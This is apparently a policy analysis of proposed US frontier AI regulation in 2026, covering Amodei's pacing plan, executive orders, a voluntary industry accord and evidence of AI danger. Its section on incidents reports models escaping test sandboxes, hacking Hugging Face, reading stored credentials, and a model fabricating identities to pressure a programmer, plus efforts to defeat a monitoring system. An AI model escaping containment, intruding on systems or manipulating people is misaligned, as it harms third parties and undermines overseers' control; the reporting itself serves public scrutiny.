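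The five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026). Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much of Amodei's essay but strongly agrees with both points.

### What the wait would do to the pace

The effect of the waiting period depends on how quickly companies produce new models. Suppose each generation takes six months and work on the next one can't begin until the wait is over. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months and a 90-day wait to about nine, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. Four generations would take 32 to 36 months instead of 24.

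A fixed wait slows progress more as the cycle gets shorter. If AI researchers cut the cycle to two months, the same 60 to 90 days would slow progress by half or more. However fast training became, a company that needed each model to build the next could produce at most about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. This is why Amodei calls the wait a speed limit.

In practice the delay would be smaller than in the illustration, because the company's researchers could keep using the previous model, try out new methods and prepare data during the wait. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He describes these estimates as highly uncertain.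 They also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

Even so, those estimates fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The waiting period alone probably wouldn't provide that much time. Either the agency would have to extend the wait well beyond 90 days, or the capability thresholds would have to account for most of the slowdown.

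Evaluators could still do useful work in 60 to 90 days, although they couldn't learn how the next model would behave. A laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novices might just fit if the participants and laboratory were ready in advance. Evaluators could also check for hidden abilities and run large groups of agents on tasks lasting several weeks, since problems like those in July may not show up when one copy answers short questions. The company could still use the model for safety and security work, so evaluators inside the company could read the records of what the model did on real jobs, which look less like tests.

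Congress would have to settle several details that could weaken the rule. A company might make many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. It might also use a half-trained version for research before the clock started. The exception for safety work would also be hard to police, because the same research often makes models both safer and more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

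### What the other companies support

The heads of the other leading labs endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, but in general terms. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, writing that the direction was correct but that "the details need working through" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These posts don't endorse the waiting period, which appeared in Amodei's legislative outline 11 weeks later. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter, a few months before he announced xAI.

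On the day of the second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, a requirement similar to Amodei's fifth principle. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, but that endorsement commits Google to much less.

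OpenAI had taken a milder position in June, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint would write the main requirements of the state laws into federal law, preempt those laws, and strengthen CAISI. But under the plan, CAISI could not block a company from releasing a model, according to a provision-by-provision review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. The institute also found that policymakers would have to build most of what the system needed to work.

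Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. As in aircraft regulation, the government could block or reverse a release that failed testing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that covered companies would have to issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

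The difference between the June plans matters for judging what OpenAI supports now. A company could accept the blueprint without ever having to delay a product on the evaluator's orders, whereas the thresholds in the November memo could delay its most valuable products. But the memo contains no legal text, and OpenAI could support thresholds in principle while opposing any particular number.

### The charge of regulatory capture

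David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to regulate in its favor. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has also raised this concern. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued assessments and audits are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb, especially if it sells a single family of models. He wrote that they would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

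A fixed compliance cost would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a challenger with $100 million in revenue would spend half. The leading companies would also have years of practice with the kinds of tests and documents the law required, because they helped invent them.

Thresholds could also protect the leading companies. If the government set a threshold just above the best model already on sale, its maker could keep selling it while competitors needed approval to build anything better. A waiting period might likewise keep companies in their current order, because a challenger that reached the frontier would have to wait just when it was ready to overtake the leader. The rules would be hardest on developers who publish their weights, since they can't withdraw a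 model if the government later objects.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in an arrangement like this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that the company was winning the AI race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic has since gone public, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected pacing to hurt the company. The other labs have a shared interest too. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as the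 ban Sanders wants.

The best reply is that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A hospital's small custom model would be exempt, so that part of Sacks's objection does not apply to the November plan. It could apply later, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify, and Anthropic's June framework would eventually replace computing thresholds with ones based on capabilities. If Congress widened the law to cover smaller models, many more companies would face the costs Sacks describes.

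Some of Amodei's requests would also be odd for a company trying to capture its regulator. Such companies usually want one national rule and less exposure to lawsuits, but he opposes broad preemption and any weakening of liability. OpenAI's June blueprint is closer to what such a company would request in this respect, since it would override state laws without letting an evaluator block a release. In any case, a rule that benefits Anthropic can still reduce the risk. Congress could limit the unfair advantage by paying for evaluations from a common fund, scaling fees to revenue and having the government, not the leading companies, write the tests.

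In September, Sacks also challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like another attempt at regulatory capture. Anthropic has partly done so. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next generation by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. These steps put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage because, as Amodei writes, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company can reverse them at any time, and 14 days is far less than it wants the law to require.

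### Whether pacing is too weak

Some supporters of a pause think that Amodei's plan would change very little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50, which he already thought was too fast ("You need to stop the car!"). After seeing the 14-day wait, he put the figure at 85. A two-week wait in a six-month cycle would slow progress by about 7 percent at most, so his estimate is close. It is less accurate for the law Amodei proposes, which has a longer wait and a power to block training.

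Lifland is more sympathetic and supports the first three principles. But he estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. He and Amodei disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. A strict pacing law might provide enough time if researchers need only a year or two, within the limits that Amodei says China's progress imposes, but a 90-day wait would add little if they need ten years.

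They also disagree about what the government should limit. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three approaches: restricting resources such as computing power, requiring companies to meet safety standards before they go further, and limiting how much progress they can make at a time. Amodei's plan uses the last two. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, since it's easier to count chips than to decide whether a model is safe enough. Leicht agrees that such caps are easy to measure but thinks companies could game them fairly easily, and he would combine all three approaches.

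Leicht also makes a case for pacing that should appeal to people who dislike regulation. If AI progress frightens politicians before anyone has worked out a careful way to slow it, they may shut down a lab or two instead. A modest limit on the pace of development now could give people who defend computer networks time to catch up and make such shutdowns less likely.

Pacing could still become much like a pause. Amodei's fifth principle, like Aguirre's test for resuming work after a pause, could hold every company at a threshold until someone learned how to meet the safety standard.

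## The case against new federal mandates

President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and several Washington think tanks oppose new federal mandates on frontier models. Most of them accept that AI can do harm. They argue that existing laws, voluntary testing and the companies' interest in keeping customers' trust can deal with most of that harm, and that the burdens of a new regulator would outweigh its benefits.

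In a December 2025 executive order, Trump wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). The order still calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework that would displace conflicting state laws, protect children and copyright, and prevent censorship. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk. In March 2026, the White House advised Congress to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists these recommendations as proposed but not enacted in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

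Cruz's SANDBOX Act would go further by loosening existing rules. A company could apply for a two-year waiver of federal regulations that impede an AI product, and could renew it for up to ten years in total. This might help a medical device maker, but it would do little for frontier model developers because there are no federal rules specific to those models to waive.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, published ten principles for AI regulation in 2023. He wants the government to regulate what AI does in particular sectors, such as banking or medicine, rather than the underlying technology. He also wants it to enforce existing laws before writing new ones, and to show that any new rule does more good than harm.

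### What delay costs

A rule that holds back a useful model harms the people who would have used it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in medicine. In 1973, Sam Peltzman examined a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their products worked. He found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law, with little sign that it had mainly kept out useless ones. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused, since the decline had begun before the law passed.

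Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to answer for it at a congressional hearing, but few patients ever learn that an earlier approval would have saved them. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure.

Cruz makes a related argument about economic growth. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he credited light regulation of the early internet with much of America's economic lead over Europe, whose economy was about as large in the early 1990s. The US economy is now roughly 50 percent larger than the European Union's at market exchange rates, though most of the gap disappears after adjusting for Europe's lower prices. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, concluded in 2024 that technology explained most of Europe's lag in productivity. He blamed this partly on regulation, but also on a shortage of investment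 and a fragmented market.

The cost depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose AI's yearly benefits to the United States grow by $300 billion each year, about 1 percent of the economy. A rule that set all AI progress back by two months would then cost about $50 billion in each later year. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the country $16 trillion. On these figures, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a comparable disaster by about 0.3 percentage points. A two-year pause would have to reduce it by nearly four points. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, but delay is clearly a much stronger argument against a pause than against a short test.

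A test before release might cause less than the full two months' delay, because the company could train its next model in the meantime and its customers could keep using the previous one. Most of the bills would also exempt specialized tools such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because such tools use far less computing power than a frontier model. But that exemption would cover a smaller share of research than it once would have, since scientists now do serious research with general-purpose models as well.

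### Rules that may fit badly

Lawmakers have often misjudged where AI was going. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing some of the act's main obligations, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

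In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a frontier AI bill because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold but relies mostly on disclosure.

The methods for testing compliance may not exist yet either. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own improvement, although OpenAI's blueprint would have companies evaluate both. She also points to cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents counted.

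People who favor light regulation conclude that the government should wait for evidence of specific harms. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who popularized the phrase "permissionless innovation", argues that developers should be free to try new things unless someone can show a serious danger. But a technology is easiest to regulate before people depend on it, when its effects are hardest to foresee. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and it gives lawmakers reasons both to act early and to wait.

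Some duties depend much less on predicting the technology. A company can protect its model weights from theft or report a break-in without any agreed test for loss of control. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill partly addresses the objection by requiring that models be studied before permanent rules are set, though it would compel companies to take part.

### Political control of models

A regulator with the power to block a model could use that power to punish a company the president disliked. It could also pressure developers to change their models' answers about politics. Because millions of people ask chatbots about public affairs, this would be a more serious abuse than political favoritism in, say, aircraft certification.

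Conservatives have raised this fear mostly about Democratic states. In the December order, Trump accused states of making companies "embed ideological bias within models". His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force a model to produce false results.

But the order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, to explain when state laws unlawfully required changes to "truthful outputs". In July, the commission proposed a policy under which companies that "alter or steer" outputs to comply with such laws could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. To enforce this policy, federal officials would have to decide which answers were truthful, which would give them a good deal of power over political speech.

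The administration's treatment of Anthropic is also good evidence that officials can misuse power over AI, or at least use it without explaining themselves. Early in 2026, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that lawmakers consider how such actions might affect companies' willingness to cooperate.

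Supporters of mandates counter that the officials in these episodes acted without any frontier AI statute, so leaving the law as it is won't prevent abuse. A statute could require written reasons, set time limits and let a court review the decision, as the FRONTIER Act would for stop orders. The degree of protection would depend on the wording. Officials could more easily abuse a law covering any "significant erosion" of civil liberties, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill does, than one limited to weapons and cyberattacks.

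### Compliance costs and open models

Opponents of mandates worry that compliance costs weigh most on small companies, a concern that also underlies the charge of regulatory capture. Some of the best evidence comes from Europe's general privacy law. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that after the law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps had probably been careless with people's data, but the researchers estimated that consumers were worse off overall.

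Estimates for AI laws are less reliable. In 2021, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation predicted that the European AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It said a business with €10 million in sales might have to spend up to €400,000 to use one high-risk system. The center relied on a study for the European Commission. That study's researchers objected that the highest figures applied only to a company with no suitable quality controls. They also pointed out that the act would treat only a small share of AI systems as high-risk.

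The European laws reach far more businesses than a frontier law would. As a rough illustration of what a frontier law might cost, suppose a developer employed 30 compliance staff at $500,000 each and paid $10 million a year for audits. The total of $25 million would be less than 1 percent of yearly AI spending for a company that just qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. It would be 7 or 8 percent for a company that just qualified for the middle tier, though that company would need a simpler audit and probably fewer staff. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier. Congress could reduce the cost to start-ups by subsidizing their first few audits or phasing in the duties.

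A law that required developers to monitor or shut down every copy of a model would in effect ban publishing weights, even if Congress helped with the costs. Researchers and small companies would lose models they can inspect, change and run cheaply, and some would turn to Chinese ones. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency studied open-weight models and found too little evidence to justify restricting them, though it recommended that the government keep watching for new risks. Models have become much more capable since then. Supporters of testing also argue that an open model should be checked more carefully before its release because it can't be recalled.

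### What existing law can do

Fraud and hacking are illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. Trump's June 2026 order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Those laws work less well when nobody intended the crime. The main federal computer-crime law generally applies to people who gain access knowingly or intentionally. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Prosecutors would have trouble showing that anyone at Anthropic meant this to happen. The systems'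 owners could still sue for negligence if they could prove that the company was careless and that they suffered a loss.

Liability has advantages over regulation. It applies to every kind of harm, doesn't require Congress to predict how the technology will develop, and leaves companies to find the cheapest way to be safe. Courts have begun to apply it to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a product liability suit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her teenage son.

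Liability works much less well for catastrophes. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little incentive to take care when it can't pay for all the harm it might do. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of it, so managers who considered only the cost of lawsuits would ignore the other $4.5 trillion. Shavell also noted that a company may escape suit altogether, for instance because the victims can't prove who caused the harm. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which chatbot the attacker had used, if any.

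Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed changing liability law so that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the risk they took as well as the harm they caused. This would not require a new regulator, but courts would have to accept a large change in the law of punitive damages and wait for a near miss that somebody could sue over. Under the more conventional arrangement for nuclear power, plant operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide around $16 billion, and Congress limits their liability beyond that. The government also licenses and inspects every plant, because insurance pays for an accident but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

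AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. The administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. There are good reasons to distrust agreements among competitors to limit production. But if the government neither orders a slowdown nor lets companies agree on one, each company can only slow down alone.

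### The June 2026 order

The administration came close to a tougher policy in the spring, when officials studied an order that would have let the government block unsafe models. Some publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. OpenAI reportedly liked the idea, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg warned of economic damage, according to the Miami Herald.

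By May the draft executive order had become voluntary, but Trump still called off the signing on May 21 because he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The draft would have invited developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, and the final order reduced the period to 30 days (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

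Under the order Trump signed on June 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners can then use it to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. The order also creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws. The order expressly doesn't authorize any mandatory license or approval for a new model.

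The order is a sensible way to give defenders a head start against hackers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, Newsday reported. But it covers models based only on their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that developers could decline to take part, that 30 days might be too short, and that the order provided no new money.

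Representative Don Beyer, who later helped write the SAFE AI Act, objected that companies could still release powerful models on their own terms under Trump's executive order (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Trump to publish the framework that agencies had drawn up under the order. They supported the goal of safe innovation but opposed a confidential process.

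### The September accord

The main alternative to a safety law among opponents of new mandates is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of five companies (Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sundar Pichai of Google) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It followed several incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems.

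Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking systems "in unintended ways". An internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The company must also hire an independent auditor or evaluator to make a separate assessment. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure that problems are dealt with. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduced much of the wording.

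The accord covers the period before release, when S. 2938 and Trump's June order have less effect. A good auditor might find problems that a company's own staff had missed or ignored. The need for one was clear on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

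However, the company chooses the auditor, and none of the four commitments requires the company to send the results to the government or the public. The accord doesn't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop. The board committee may also have limited power. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

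A company that breaks the accord faces no automatic penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He could criticize the company or steer federal contracts elsewhere, and he told reporters he was considering a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Other laws might apply indirectly. The FTC could treat a false public claim of compliance as deception, and investors misled by the claim might sue. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, so a company that wrote the accord's promises into its framework would make them enforceable there. A company could still openly withdraw from the accord.

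The signers disagree about what should come next. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

AI companies have made similar promises before, with mixed results. In July 2023, seven of them made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing and protecting model weights, and nine more joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores probably understate what the companies did, since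 a company might have good security it hasn't disclosed, but outsiders can't rely on promises they can't check.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) lists the signers, which include every company that signed Trump's accord except Nvidia. They agreed that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish policies for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 published policies, some from companies outside the original 16. The promise had some effect, since only a few companies had such policies before Seoul.

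Companies have been less reliable when keeping a promise conflicted with a launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later, and 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety policy by about three months. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. That may be a reasonable response to competition, but it also means one careless company could lead the others to lower their standards.

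Voluntary commitments can still lead to legislation. California, New York and Illinois built theirs around the kind of safety policy that companies first published by choice. METR found that in three of the policies it studied, companies said they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards. Six companies have now promised both under the accord. Supporters of mandates would make those promises compulsory, so that a company couldn't drop them when a competitor got ahead.

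## How strong is the evidence of danger?

Whether the companies' promises are enough depends on how near and how large the danger is. On the rough figures given earlier for the losses from delay, a two-year pause would have to cut the yearly chance of a pandemic-sized disaster by nearly four percentage points for its benefits to outweigh those losses. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent might therefore justify the pause, but at 1 percent even removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough. If the pause ended 20 years before the danger arrived, researchers would mostly have spent the extra time studying models that differ from the dangerous ones.

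Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so people on all sides argue from incidents in which models got out of their developers' control, from measurements of how fast AI is improving, and from forecasts.

### The July 2026 escape

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into some of the computers that run its live service. The company called it "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). Days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

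OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in what it called a "highly isolated" environment and with some of their usual safeguards reduced. It had told them to look for complex ways to break into systems. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reported that it had apparently not told them to attack Hugging Face. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them with the test. They had also attacked OpenAI's own internal systems, according to the company's technical report (OpenAI, 2026).

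The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They reached passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had reached more outside services than it first reported, including customers' systems at other AI infrastructure companies. The breach was serious, but the disclosed harm fell far short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe.

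People who fear losing control of AI see the incident as an early example of it. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter". The models used unauthorized means to pursue an ordinary goal, doing well on a test. A more capable model that behaved the same way could do much more damage.

Others see a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI asked its models to hack, loosened their safeguards and put them in an environment they could get out of. People who hold this view would respond with better containment and testing, which is roughly what Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Ortutay and her colleagues. A separate incident fits this explanation well. OpenAI disclosed that an outside testing firm, Irregular, had told some OpenAI models that they had no internet access when a setup mistake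 had given them access. In one exercise, the made-up target happened to have the same name as a real website. The models had good reason to think the site was part of the exercise, so the fault lay mostly with the people who set up the exercise.

The Hugging Face case is harder to explain that way, because the models had to defeat security controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased model also escaped from its environment during other tests, though without entering another company's systems. Those escapes suggest that the behavior wasn't a fluke, though OpenAI didn't disclose when they happened. The company's list of remedies covers both explanations, with stronger network protections as well as closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and changes to how it trains them.

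Better containment also wouldn't prevent every kind of misconduct. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said it found no evidence of real-world harm.

These incidents are good evidence that today's models sometimes do harmful things their developers never asked for, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Without knowing how many tests went normally, outsiders can't tell how often models misbehave, and none of these models is known to have sought power for its own sake. But developers can't yet count on catching a worse case. In the fall, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on three weeks they had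 spent trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR says they found several new weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use.

### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is improving faster than before, companies have less time to fix such weaknesses before the next models arrive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research and development (R&D). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR couldn't freely explore the company's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in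 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. METR estimated that the company's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and that month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a checkable result) is about twice as fast, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

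Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The conclusion also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that this explanation fails once internal models are included.

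METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but says this is substantially uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". The public evidence that the acceleration is happening is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about its cause.

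Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details about what might slow the company down. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a plausible reason and, for anyone who favors pacing, a good one. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges. They have some grounds to trust it, because METR kept the right to disclose when its findings depended on something Anthropic had removed. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

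A more basic weakness of benchmarks is that they favor problems with clear answers, which much valuable work doesn't have. They also stop being informative once models solve nearly everything on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Revenue is a partial check on test scores, since customers pay for useful work. In the spring, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reported that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, so some of the apparent acceleration came from its rising share of the total.

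### Whether the acceleration will compound

If progress has doubled in speed, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the arithmetic. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, allows for any factor between two and three.

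Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of today's boost to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. That agreement gives only limited reassurance, because METR (2026) warned in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report that people answering such surveys have trouble judging how much AI speeds them up.

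Cotra reckons that if better models keep speeding up research, and faster research keeps producing better models, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a lot to conclude from one year of data. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought analysis, identifies two main obstacles, the limited supply of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new generation, and finds plausible ways around both. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because its evidence on bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

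Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that an AI designing its own successor is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company has an interest in seeming both powerful and responsible, so its claim alone is limited evidence. METR's assessment deserves more weight because METR's staff had not expected a large speed-up.

### Anthropic's report and its own threshold

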